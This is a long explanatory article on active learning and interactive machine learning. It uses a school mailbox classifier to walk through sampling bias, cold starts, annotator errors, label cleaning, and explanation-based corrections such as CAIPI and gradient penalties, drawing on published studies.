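4. It looks for the nearest unlabelled messages. Absence notes and angry complaints are both 2 away, while polite complaints are 4 away, so it asks about one of the nearer kinds. The answer agrees with the threshold, which stays at 7.

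Step 4 then repeats until the budget runs out. After 200 answers, the program has never asked about a polite complaint and misclassifies all 100 of them, for an error rate of 10%. Yet it makes no mistakes on the messages the secretary has labelled. Two hundred random labels would include about 20 polite complaints and two absence notes, enough to put the threshold in the right place.

This is sampling bias. The labelled examples no longer represent the pool, because the model's earlier predictions determined which ones the secretary saw. More questions would not help until the program had run out of angry complaints to ask about.

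### The cold start

The program went wrong because none of its first ten labels covered an important tenth of the pool. Researchers use the term "cold start" for the difficulty of choosing queries with a barely trained model. The model's probabilities are still unreliable, so the message it ranks as least certain may be an almost arbitrary choice.

The usual remedy is to label more random examples first. *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026) tested this on a program that predicts which fruit a harvesting robot can reach. Uncertainty sampling generally beat random labelling once the starting set had 30 or 50 labels, and its advantage was largest in the early rounds of questions.

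Other evidence suggests that the choice of starting examples matters less. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) simulated active learning on 92 datasets under about 4.6 million combinations of settings, and found that changing the random starting set had little effect on the overall results. But every starting set contained an example of each class, which avoids one of the worst cold starts. Pooling results over many datasets can also hide individual runs ruined by an unlucky start.

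### Correcting for the selection

Training normally minimises the average error on the labelled examples, on the assumption that they resemble the data the model will meet later. If the program chose some kinds of example too often, it can give them less weight in the average. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that remove the bias exactly for a fixed model. With N examples in the pool and M labels in total, the weight of the m-th example chosen is

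1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the program chose that example at that step. Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Suppose instead that the office takes 200 labels from a pool of 1,000. If the first message chosen was ten times as likely to come up as under random selection, its weight is about 0.28. If it was a tenth as likely, its weight is about 8.2.

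The correction works only if every unlabelled example has some chance of being selected. A program that always takes the least certain message gives all the others a probability of zero, and weighting cannot make up for 100 polite complaints that the program could never select. The program therefore has to choose partly at random, for example by turning its scores into selection probabilities or by occasionally picking a random message.

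Removing the bias does not always improve the model. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the weights improved linear regression, which is too simple to fit every example. With neural networks trained to recognise images, the weights made little difference or made the results slightly worse. Large networks overfit, so their errors are lower on the training examples than on new ones. Active learning selects unusually hard examples, which raises the training error, so the two biases partly cancel out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the weights mainly for simple models and for estimating how accurate a finished model is.

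That second use matters to the secretary. The program's mistakes on its own queries are a poor guide to its accuracy. They usually make the program look less accurate than it is, because the queries are hard, but in the example with the polite complaints they would make it look perfect. A cooperative learner should also leave people with an accurate view of its ability, and uncertainty sampling makes that harder unless the office checks a random sample too.

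### Uneven gains, and labels that outlive the model

Experiments on text have produced smaller gains than the theory might suggest. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, trained three kinds of classifier on four datasets of short texts, including film and product reviews, and averaged ten runs with a simulated annotator. With 20% of the pool labelled, uncertainty sampling beat random labelling in ten of the twelve combinations, but the differences in accuracy ranged only from a loss of 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 1.8.

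For each dataset, some query rule usually beat random labelling, but the best rule varied between datasets. Lowell and colleagues point out that a real project can't try them all, because comparing query rules takes extra labels, which active learning is meant to avoid.

They also asked what happens when an office replaces its classifier but keeps the labels. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, on film reviews that an SVM had selected. It reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when trained on the same number of random reviews. Across the four datasets, the LSTM did worse with examples chosen by another model than with random ones in seven of eight comparisons. For finding names of people, places and organisations in text, however, examples chosen by one model worked at least as well for the other as random examples did.

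These models are now old, but reusing selected labels is still risky. An office that expects to change its classifier every year may get more lasting value from a random sample.

### Why comparisons disagree

Later studies have not established how much labelling active learning typically saves. Gonsior and colleagues list earlier comparisons that contradict one another. In one, random labelling beat most query rules in 89% of the experiments. In another, more than half of the rules had no significant advantage over random labelling. Others recommended different versions of uncertainty sampling.

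Gonsior and colleagues investigated these contradictions and found that the way a software library implements a query rule can affect the results more than the choice of rule. They also checked whether random subsets of their 4.6 million combinations gave the same ranking of the rules as the full set. Subsets of fewer than about 2,000 combinations often gave very different rankings, while those with about 4,000 or more agreed closely with the full set. Several of the earlier studies had used fewer than 1,000. This is good evidence that small comparisons can't reliably identify the best rule.

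In recent applications, whether uncertainty sampling beats random labelling can depend on how success is measured. *From orbital analysis to active learning* (2025) predicted an energy gap in light-emitting molecules. Uncertainty sampling reduced the average error from 0.058 to 0.054 electronvolts, about 7%. In a separate comparison of six rules, the best reached 0.069 and random labelling 0.072. The random result had a spread of 0.005, so the difference may be noise. One rule, which aimed at particular target values, did much worse than random labelling.

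*Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) applied active learning to the design of a car part. Compared with the best randomly trained model, the active learner had 37% lower squared error but 25% higher absolute error. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so the active learner probably made fewer large mistakes and more small ones. A manufacturer would have to decide which kind matters more. The active learner also used about 76,000 labels, compared with 60,000 for the random one, but increasing the number of random labels to as many as 100,000 brought no further improvement.

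*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of work on wildlife data, calls it "a critical flaw" to leave out the random baseline. Query rules can lose their advantage over random labelling after a cold start, with large batches, or when the data change between training and use. The largest gains in the review came from rules that combine uncertainty and variety. Choosing more varied examples might have led the mailbox program to the polite complaints.

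### Have pretrained models reduced the advantage?

Many text classifiers now start from a language model pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. This could make active learning more useful, because the model can draw on what it learned in pretraining at the cold start, but it could also reduce the benefit, because a pretrained model needs fewer labels however they are chosen.

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. They described 33 active learning projects with human annotators from 2020 onwards. Most projects used language models, usually small ones such as BERT, and uncertainty sampling was the most common query rule. Respondents called 91% of the projects successful and said active learning had been effective in 67%. These figures are opinions, with no random baseline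 for comparison, and the survey team had specifically invited people who had published on active learning. The survey closed in January 2025, and only two projects used a model with a billion parameters or more.

Romberg and colleagues cite one study in which language models halved the manual effort of active learning compared with older models, but they note that few studies make this comparison directly. Even a halving wouldn't show whether the query rule had become more or less useful, because pretrained models also learn faster from randomly chosen examples. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested active learning methods on BERT, but it doesn't settle the question either, because it included no older models and found no method consistently best.

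The practical advantage could shrink even if the query rule works as well as before. Suppose an older classifier needed 2,000 random labels or 1,000 chosen ones, and a pretrained model needs 200 or 100. Active learning still halves the work, but it now saves the secretary 100 answers instead of 1,000. That may not justify the effort of setting it up. Among the survey's respondents who had chosen other methods, 37% gave this effort as a reason for avoiding active learning.

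## What changes when the answers come from real people?

The comparison with random labelling assumed a secretary who never makes a mistake. Without that assumption, learning can fail, as Kevin Lang and Eric Baum found in the early 1990s. They tried to train a program to recognise handwritten digits, using an algorithm that constructs its own queries instead of taking them from a pool. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

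A pool prevents part of this problem. Real people wrote nearly all the messages in the school's pool, so most of them mean something. But uncertainty sampling still picks the messages closest to the boundary between categories, and Angluin and colleagues point out that people are typically inconsistent about where a concept's boundary lies. The message that would teach the program most may therefore be one the secretary is likely to label wrongly.

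Messages that the program can't classify confidently aren't always hard for the secretary. The secretary can easily label the first message about mould, for example, even though the program's prediction is uncertain. As the classifier improves, though, its boundary should move closer to the secretary's, and the secretary will find more of the remaining questions hard.

In *Enhancing Human-in-the-Loop Learning for Binary Sentiment Word Classification*, Martin-Urcelay, Rozell and Bloch found that the average rating of how positive or negative a word is became more extreme, roughly linearly, with the word's distance from the boundary between the two classes. Neutral words such as "table" lie near the boundary, and people label them inconsistently.

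### More wrong labels, or more harmful ones?

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) distinguishes two ways annotators' mistakes could undermine uncertainty sampling. The first, exposure, is that the program collects more wrong labels because it asks about examples that people often get wrong. The second, location, is that a wrong label near the boundary does more damage than one elsewhere. The office can ask a second person about hard messages if the problem is exposure, but it may need a different query rule if the problem is location.

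Uy used three datasets with two classes each: 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 signals from a gamma-ray telescope. The learner, a logistic regression model, started with 20 correct labels and requested five more at a time until it had 120. Uy repeated every comparison 100 times.

All the annotators' mistakes were simulated. Under random noise, every label was equally likely to be wrong. Under difficulty-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label was

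ρ + γ × (d − average d)

where ρ is the overall error rate, d is the example's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ controls how steeply errors increase with difficulty. To measure difficulty, Uy trained a separate model on correct labels and gave the highest values to examples with a probability near 0.5. Suppose the overall error rate is 10% and the average difficulty is 0.2. Uy's formula for γ then gives about 0.39, so the easiest examples get wrong labels 2% of the time and the hardest about 42%. If the program's queries had an average difficulty of 0.7, about 30% of its labels would be wrong.

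With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat labelling randomly chosen examples on all three datasets. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) was 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points higher, averaged over the whole run. On the tumours, difficulty-dependent noise reduced this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than random noise did, at overall error rates from 2.5% to 20%. Uy found no reliable difference between the effects of the two kinds of noise on the banknotes or the telescope signals. Even at an error rate of 30%, uncertainty sampling was still more accurate on average on every dataset, although on the tumours it had lost its lead by the last label.

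Uy tested whether the location of mistakes matters by comparing difficulty-dependent noise with random noise that gave uncertainty sampling the same average share of wrong labels. If mistakes near the boundary were especially harmful, the learner should have done worse with difficulty-dependent noise. Uy found no reliable sign of this. On the telescope signals, the learner did better with difficulty-dependent noise at two error rates, by 1.4 and 1.9 points. This is fair evidence against a general rule that mistakes near the boundary do extra damage, though the comparison covered only the final budget of 120 labels. It also used a model's estimate of difficulty, which may not match what people find hard.

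On the telescope data, uncertainty sampling had a separate problem, even with correct labels. It improved balanced accuracy by 1.1 points over random sampling, but when at most 1% of background signals could pass as gamma rays, the share of real gamma rays it found was 3.2 points lower. Random sampling would have been better for astronomers who need few false alarms.

### Eight methods with real annotators

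Totakura and colleagues used real people's mistakes. They hired workers through the freelancing site Upwork to label 3,000 news stories by subject, 3,000 complaints about financial products by type, and 3,000 film plots by genre. Nine or ten people labelled each text. The learner started with 500 correct labels and then drew on these stored answers. More accurate annotators charged more, from 1 to 10 units per answer, and the learner could spend 100 units per round.

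Four of the eight methods selected texts without regard to who answered: random choice, entropy, Coreset (which selects examples that represent the pool) and BADGE (which combines uncertainty with variety). CEAL and ImpOr assigned each text to the annotator they estimated to be best. ActiveLab and Incremental could collect answers from several people for the same text.

| Texts | Average annotator accuracy | Leading methods | Compared with random choice |
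|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 74% | ActiveLab, Incremental, ImpOr | Ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.08 to 0.13) |
| Financial complaints | 79% | ActiveLab | Significantly better (p < 0.01) |
| Film plots | 57% | Incremental | Significantly better (p = 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The three leaders on news stories did significantly better than random choice when the budget per round was 50, 200 or 300. With only three runs per setting and dozens of comparisons, small differences in the ranking mean little.

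Entropy, the only plain form of uncertainty sampling in the comparison, did poorly on news stories, particularly with the larger budgets. Totakura and colleagues write that every method significantly beat random choice on the financial complaints, but their table gives p = 0.47 for entropy.

Their counts also provide a rough test of exposure with real mistakes. When the learner chose texts at random, annotators gave the correct label for 71% of the queried news stories, 72% of the complaints and 57% of the film plots. When it chose by entropy, they did so for 66%, 67% and 50%. Both methods picked annotators at random, so entropy most likely selected texts that people found harder. The counts varied a lot from round to round, but annotators were less accurate with entropy on all three datasets.

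How much wrong labels matter depends on how much the model has already learned. On the film plots, Incremental did best with about three correct labels from only four queries per round, while ImpOr did worst with 13 correct labels from 28 queries. On news stories, ImpOr was among the leaders even though fewer than a third of its queries produced a correct label. The model had already learned most of what it could from its 500 correct labels, and further answers barely changed its accuracy.

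Totakura and colleagues also replaced the people with ten classifiers, a common way to simulate fallible annotators. Most methods then stagnated or got worse on the news stories. All ten classifiers had learned from the same starting texts as the model, so their labels probably gave it little new information. Someone who reads the news brings knowledge from outside those texts, even if they make just as many mistakes.

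### Refusals and easier questions

The Upwork workers could enter 0 if they were unsure, and the program would discard the text. They entered 0 for 3% of the news stories, 8% of the complaints and 3% of the film plots. Yet they got about four in ten film plots wrong, so most of the time they either guessed or didn't realise they were unsure. An office therefore can't rely on a "don't know" button to catch most mistakes.

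A refusal to answer is usually safer than a wrong answer. Angluin and colleagues studied learners that construct queries and can also check whether a proposed rule is right. They showed that if such a learner can efficiently learn something when some answers are wrong, it can also do so when some answers are missing. They left open whether the reverse is true. They also suggested that if nobody can classify an example, it may not matter how the finished classifier labels it.

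Another option is to change the question. Martin-Urcelay and colleagues show a person four words and ask them to choose the most positive or most negative one and label it. Choosing the most positive of four words is often easier than labelling a neutral word like "table", and the choice also gives information about the other three. Their program selects the four words using a rule similar to BALD.

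The program needed about 500 such questions to reach 75% accuracy, compared with more than 2,000 when each question was only about the label of a single word. Each question takes longer, because the person has four words to read. Martin-Urcelay and colleagues also simulated the answers, although they based them on the average and spread of real ratings.

### Fatigue and unequal skill

Annotators also differ widely in skill. Among Totakura and colleagues' workers, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points on the news stories and 24 on the film plots.

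Fatigue is harder to study from stored answers. The Upwork workers probably got tired, since they spent an estimated 20 to 25 hours on their 3,000 texts. But they all worked through the texts in a fixed order, long before any query rule chose among them, so answers like these can't show what happens when a program sends somebody one hard case after another.

Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a program that chooses annotators by their mood, fatigue and past accuracy. It led to fewer labelling errors than a version that ignored mood and fatigue, and the final model's accuracy also improved, but by less. The annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue made their work worse. The experiment therefore shows that a program can use information about fatigue, but not how much fatigue affects real annotators or how an office could measure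 it.

### Choosing the annotator as well as the example

*Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) proposes choosing the example and the annotator together. The program looks for the pair with the greatest expected benefit within its budget. Suppose the head teacher is better than the secretary at recognising legal complaints, but an hour of the head's time costs five times as much. Asking the head about ordinary messages wastes money, but the secretary may mislabel a solicitor's letter. Donmez and Carbonell report that their method beat relying on a single fallible annotator "in most cases". Totakura and colleagues point out that the annotators in this study were also simulated.

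The program also has to estimate how accurate each annotator is. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* does this during active learning. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* also tracks how likely each collected label is to be correct, and uses this to choose the next annotator.

However, an annotator's overall accuracy can be misleading. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* analyses a learner that can query an expert and a cheaper, less reliable annotator. The cheaper one reduces the number of expert labels needed if the two annotators agree on a constant fraction of the examples near the decision boundary. A temp who sorts obvious messages perfectly but guesses on every hard one would have high average accuracy but be little help with uncertainty sampling.

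*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending the most uncertain examples to the most reliable annotators. In one of the paper's simulations, the expected error is the example's entropy multiplied by one minus the annotator's accuracy. Suppose two messages have entropies of 0.9 and 0.2, and the secretary is right 90% of the time and a temp 60%. If the secretary takes the harder message, the expected errors are 0.09 and 0.08. If they swap, the temp's expected error on the harder message is 0.36. Ahadi and colleagues proved that their assignment minimises the largest expected error, as long as errors become more likely with uncertainty and less likely with skill. Their full method, OLAS, also skips examples when the expected error is above a limit.

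In simulations on five datasets, OLAS nearly always did best, often by a wide margin, but the test heavily favoured it. The simulation made a label wrong whenever its expected error reached 0.2. OLAS's own limit was also 0.2, so it could avoid almost every wrong label. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two thresholds should be independent.

They also tested OLAS on music clips that 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, had labelled by genre. Fewer than 10% of the possible worker-clip pairs had real answers, so a model fitted to the workers' behaviour supplied most of the rest. The table gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed examples and false alarms.

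| How the program chose clips | How it chose workers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.650 |
| Entropy | Random | 0.671 |
| Random | Most reliable for the hardest clips | 0.677 |
| OLAS | OLAS | 0.682 |
| Entropy | Most reliable for the hardest clips | 0.690 |

Matching workers to clips helped about as much as choosing the clips by entropy, and combining the two worked best. The extra limit in OLAS brought no benefit. In another test, which used real warranty claims from Ford but simulated technicians, OLAS scored highest, but its lead over the next-best methods was not statistically significant.

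The policy may also be unfair to annotators. Someone who makes a few early mistakes will then get mostly easy examples and have little chance to show skill on hard ones. Ahadi and colleagues suggest setting aside a small part of the budget for examples outside each person's usual range.

### Asking more than once

Asking again doesn't help if the secretary would give the same wrong answer every time, but asking different people can. Suppose three people each choose the right one of two folders 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 84% of the time, but the office has used three answers on one message.

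Whether it is worth asking several people about the same example depends on how selectively the program does it. In Totakura and colleagues' experiments, methods that could ask several people tended to beat those that looked for the single best annotator. In Ahadi and colleagues' music test, taking a majority vote on every clip gave the worst result, an F1 of 0.577, because it used so many answers per clip that the program learned from far fewer clips. ActiveLab avoids this by weighing another label for an old example against a first label for a new one.

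Other studies with real annotators also support checking selectively. *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution* (Sun, Kotek and colleagues) used inconsistencies between annotations to reduce labelling errors by as much as 20–30% compared with other common strategies. In *Scalpel-CD* (Yang, Smirnova and colleagues, 2019), a program searched training data for suspicious labels. Crowd workers inspected only 2.8% of the examples, and label quality improved by 12.9%.

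Voting can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. All the annotators in Totakura and colleagues' study gave the wrong label for 89 of the 3,000 news stories. One of these stories reported that currency traders expected the dollar to fall. Its official subject was "World", but nine people chose "Business" and one chose "Sports". Many readers would also choose "Business". Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about what the classes mean, and the office can only resolve those by defining its folders more clearly.

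### Questioning a doubtful label

A program can also ask someone to reconsider a label. Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, call this skeptical learning. The program estimates how reliable its own label and the user's are, and tries to resolve the conflict when they disagree. Zeni and colleagues found that users differed too much for one policy to suit everyone. In *Dealing with Mislabeling via Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhang, Passerini and Giunchiglia (2020) applied the approach to a project on student life, which used sensor data to recognise where students were and how they were travelling. They found that annotation mistakes were unexpectedly common.

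*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) identifies a weakness in skeptical learning: it checks only new labels. Early on, the model is too uncertain to flag any labels, so wrong ones get into the training data and stay there. They can make the model more likely to accept similar mistakes later.

Their program, CINCER, checks old labels too. It first calculates how suspicious a new label is:

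suspicion = P(model's label) − P(person's label)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each label. If the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.9 and the secretary answers "other", the suspicion is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When this reaches a set threshold, CINCER looks for the earlier example that best explains the disagreement. This is roughly the one whose removal would most increase the probability of the secretary's answer. Refitting the model without each earlier example in turn would take too long, so CINCER estimates the effect mathematically. It considers only examples that already have the label the model predicted.

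The secretary then sees both messages and can change either label. The new answer may be the mistake if the old message really is a complaint, but if the old label is wrong, it may have misled the model. Teso and colleagues report that checking both labels produced substantially better data and models than checking new labels alone.

An office would still have to consider how people react to being questioned. A secretary who gives in too easily may replace a correct label with a wrong one that the model predicted confidently. Showing people the model's answer can create this pressure. XAL, an experiment on explanations in active learning, found both anchoring on the model's answer and a fall in label accuracy.

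The check is also weakest on the kind of message that uncertainty sampling selects most often. If the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.52, the suspicion can't exceed 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, whatever the secretary answers. A mistake on such a message would pass the check at first. CINCER might find it later, if the wrong label made a correct answer about another message look suspicious.

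## How does a correction become something the model learns?

A standard classifier learns from labelled examples, so when the secretary corrects a label, the program replaces the wrong label and refits. A struck-out word is harder to use, because the mailbox classifier has no input for statements about which words matter, like "Monday is irrelevant". The program has to translate the correction into something that changes the fit, such as extra training examples or a new penalty during training.

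### CAIPI, step by step

CAIPI uses extra examples. Teso and Kersting, in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, set it out as a loop, which in the school office would run as follows:

1. Fit the classifier to the labelled messages.
2. Select a message from the pool, using any query rule.
3. Predict its folder.
4. Explain the prediction by highlighting the words that contributed most to it.
5. Show the secretary the message, the prediction and the explanation. The secretary gives the correct label and, where necessary, strikes out highlighted words that are irrelevant.
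6. Turn each struck-out word into c new training examples, called counterexamples. The office sets the number c in advance.
7. Add the message and its counterexamples to the labelled set, and remove the message from the pool.
8. Refit the classifier. Return to step 2 unless the budget has run out or the model is good enough.

A counterexample is a copy of the message with the struck-out word replaced and the label kept. "Refund for Monday's lunch, please" might become "Refund for Thursday's lunch, please" and "Refund for Friday's lunch, please", both labelled as complaints. The program can pick the replacement at random, use a fixed alternative, or copy the word in that place from another training example of the same class. Copying would be useless here, because every labelled complaint mentions Monday.

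In step 5, the secretary makes no correction if the prediction is right for the right reasons, strikes out words if it is right for the wrong reasons, and gives only the correct label if it is wrong.

The explanation of a wrong prediction can still point to the right words, although Teso and Kersting reason that it must be wrong too. For example, the program might misfile "Thanks for the refund" because it gives bad weights to "thanks" and "refund", which are both relevant. And when a wrong prediction does rest on an irrelevant word such as "Monday", CAIPI does not collect a correction for it.

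### How LIME finds the words to highlight

Anyone can read the weights of the mailbox classifier, but a neural network has no such readable list. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains single predictions of any model using only the model's outputs. CAIPI uses LIME for step 4, though other explanation methods would also work.

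LIME makes many variants of the message by deleting words and records the model's prediction for each. Suppose the model gives the original lunch message a 0.9 probability of being a complaint. Without "Monday" the probability is 0.6, without "refund" it is 0.5, and without either it is 0.2. Deleting "lunch" or "please" doesn't change the probability. A simple formula reproduces these results by starting at 0.2, adding 0.4 if "refund" is present, and adding 0.3 if "Monday" is present, so LIME would highlight those two words.

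Real models rarely follow such a formula exactly, so LIME looks for the simple model g that comes closest to the real model f near the message x. It minimises

Σ s(x, x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

over the variants x′, where s gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. It also limits how many words may have a weight other than zero, so that the explanation stays short.

Because LIME samples its variants at random, it can give different explanations of the same prediction. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each prediction and kept the words that appeared most often. They warn that a barely trained model can produce arbitrarily bad explanations, which may draw people's attention to the wrong part of a query, so they suggest turning explanations on only after some initial rounds.

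### Why counterexamples shrink an irrelevant weight

The effect is easiest to see in a support vector machine. It uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every labelled complaint a total of at least +1 and every labelled non-complaint a total of at most −1.

Suppose the labelled set contains one complaint with the words "refund" and "Monday", and one other message with neither. The SVM gives each word a weight of 1 and sets the constant to −1. The complaint then totals 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, and the other message totals −1. The two words get equal weights because nothing in the labels favours one over the other.

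The secretary now strikes out "Monday", and CAIPI adds a copy of the complaint that contains only "refund". With the old weights, the copy totals 0, which is too low. The best weights are now 2 for "refund" and 0 for "Monday". Both versions of the complaint total exactly +1 and differ only in "Monday", so that word's weight must be 0.

Teso and Kersting's general argument has the same form. If two counterexamples both lie exactly on the margin, their totals are equal, so the weights must cancel out over the features that differ. If only one struck-out feature differs, its weight must be zero. In messier data, where few counterexamples lie exactly on the margin, they only push the weight toward zero.

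Counterexamples away from the margin have no effect. If the secretary had struck out "Monday" in a complaint that says "refund" twice, the copy would already total 2 − 1 = +1 under the original weights. The SVM would not change, and "Monday" would keep its weight of 1 even though the secretary had called it irrelevant.

A correction can also shift weight to the wrong word. Suppose the original complaint also contained "canteen", so that the three words each started with a weight of about 0.67. After the secretary strikes out "Monday", the copy still contains the other two words. The new weights are 1 for "refund", 0 for "Monday" and 1 for "canteen", so the program now relies more on "canteen". If the explanation shows only two words at a time, the secretary may not find this out until a later round. A cooperative learner should change in the way the person correcting it intends, and this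 one does so only partly.

### What the simulated corrections achieved

Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI's corrections on three tasks with a simulated annotator, whose corrections were always right and identified all the irrelevant features in the explanation.

The largest improvement came on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The experiment followed an earlier one in adding a 4 × 4 patch of pixels to a random corner of each picture. The shade of the patch revealed the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on the patched pictures scored 97.8% on the training set and 48.2% on the test set, so it had learned to rely on the patches.

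They then added counterexamples for every training picture, with the patch randomised. Most of the gain came from the first counterexample per picture, which raised test accuracy to 82.1%. Three per picture raised it to 85.1% and five to 85.8%.

The program in this experiment corrected the whole training set at once, without a query rule, so this was not active learning. The result shows that tens of thousands of counterexamples can remove a known shortcut, but we still don't know how much 200 answers from the secretary would help.

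The "colors" task did involve queries. Each picture was a 5 × 5 grid of pixels in four possible colours. Positive pictures satisfied two rules: the four corners had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Negative pictures satisfied neither, so labels alone couldn't show which rule to use. Teso and Kersting picked one rule as the target and corrected any explanation that pointed to pixels the rule didn't use.

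The effect of corrections can depend on the classifier that receives them. With closest-to-margin queries, they had little effect on a standard L2 SVM, which minimises the sum of squared weights and so tends to spread weight over many features. The task had 300 features, one for each pair of pixels that might match, and Teso and Kersting think the model had enough freedom to keep using both rules. An L1 SVM, which minimises the sum of the absolute weights and so tends to use few features, responded much better. Without corrections, it leaned towards the top-row rule, but it turned clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections favoured that rule. When they favoured the top-row rule, it learned that rule faster.

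The third task was to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, using logistic regression and uncertainty sampling. Corrections steadily improved the explanations for both the queries and the test posts. But an automatic procedure had decided which fifth of the words counted as relevant. A human reader might disagree with its choices or overlook some irrelevant words. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when corrections may be unreliable.

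That precaution matters because a mistaken correction creates false training data. If the explanation for "I am not happy with the coach" highlights "not", a secretary might strike it out as a filler word. CAIPI could then add "I am happy with the coach" to the training data, labelled as a complaint.

### Penalising the gradient instead

The main alternative to counterexamples changes what training minimises. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient, which measures how much a model's output would change if one input feature changed slightly. If a feature is irrelevant, its gradient should be close to zero. They therefore added a penalty to the usual training loss:

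loss = Σ −log(probability of the correct label) + λ₁ Σ (A · ∂/∂x Σ log p)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term rewards right answers. In the second term, A is 1 for each feature a person has marked as irrelevant in a given example and 0 otherwise, x is the feature's value, and the inner sum adds the log probabilities of all the classes. The third term keeps the model's parameters θ small.

This method needs no invented messages, so nobody has to decide what should replace "Monday". The model can also still use a marked feature if the labels strongly support it, which helps when the marks are imprecise. But the method works only for models with usable gradients, which excludes decision trees. Marking features is also awkward when single features mean little to people, as with pixels.

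Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. The office couldn't choose λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-back messages, because those messages contain the same misleading "Monday". If λ₁ is much too high, the penalty outweighs the labels and the model does no better than guessing.

For the mailbox classifier with a logistic curve, the penalty on a struck-out word with weight w is (1 − 2p)² · w², where p is the probability that the message is a complaint. If w is 2 and p is 0.95, the penalty is 3.24 before multiplying by λ₁. If p is 0.5, the penalty is zero, so the correction has no effect on the kind of message that uncertainty sampling selects. A version that uses only the predicted class instead gives the largest penalty at 0.5. Ross and colleagues found the two versions comparable in accuracy but preferred the first version because it was slightly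 more stable.

They invented the patch test and the colors task. Their network's test accuracy was 55% on handwritten digits with planted patches and 96% on ordinary digits. Penalising the network's gradients in the patches restored accuracy to the ordinary level. In the colors task, they had to mark about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the data, to make the network switch rules. Fifty were enough when every small batch of training data included some marked ones.

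Corrections can also reduce the number of labels a model needs. Once Ross and colleagues had marked everything but the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, instead of almost 10,000. But marks like these nearly reveal the rule, and someone who knows enough to make them could almost write the classifier by hand.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the penalty to GradCAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions supporting a prediction. A person can then mark a region instead of individual pixels.

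### How the methods compare

In Teso and Kersting's patch test, penalising input gradients gave 85.3% accuracy, about the same as using three to five counterexamples per picture. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on planted patches and on a set of skin images. The table gives test accuracy for four of them. HINT rewards a model for using relevant regions instead of penalising it for using irrelevant ones.

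| Method | Patched digits | Patched clothing | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Same pictures without patches | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

Counterexamples and input-gradient penalties removed nearly all the damage from the patches. HINT failed on the clothing images, probably because a model can use both the right region and the patch. No method improved accuracy on the skin images. Planted patches are an easy case, since they mislead the model badly and the experimenter knows exactly where they are.

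Friedrich and colleagues also scored how much each model's explanations still focused on the wrong region. On the patched digits, the input-gradient penalty reduced this score to 0% when they measured it with input gradients. With LIME, the score was still 32%, down from 60% without correction. An office that checks a correction with the same kind of explanation it used to make it may therefore conclude too early that the problem is gone.

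Methods that change a model's focus may also make it less accurate. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, trained a network to classify people in 1,830 photographs as male or female. They simulated corrections by using existing outlines of the people to mark everything else as irrelevant. Before correction, 74% of the weight in the network's explanations fell on the background, and its accuracy was 74.6%. The CAIPI setting that shifted focus most cut the background share to 58%, but accuracy fell to 66.1%. Gradient penalties lowered the share to 64–69% and accuracy to 68–72%. One combination of the two methods lowered the share to 54%, with accuracy at 74.9%.

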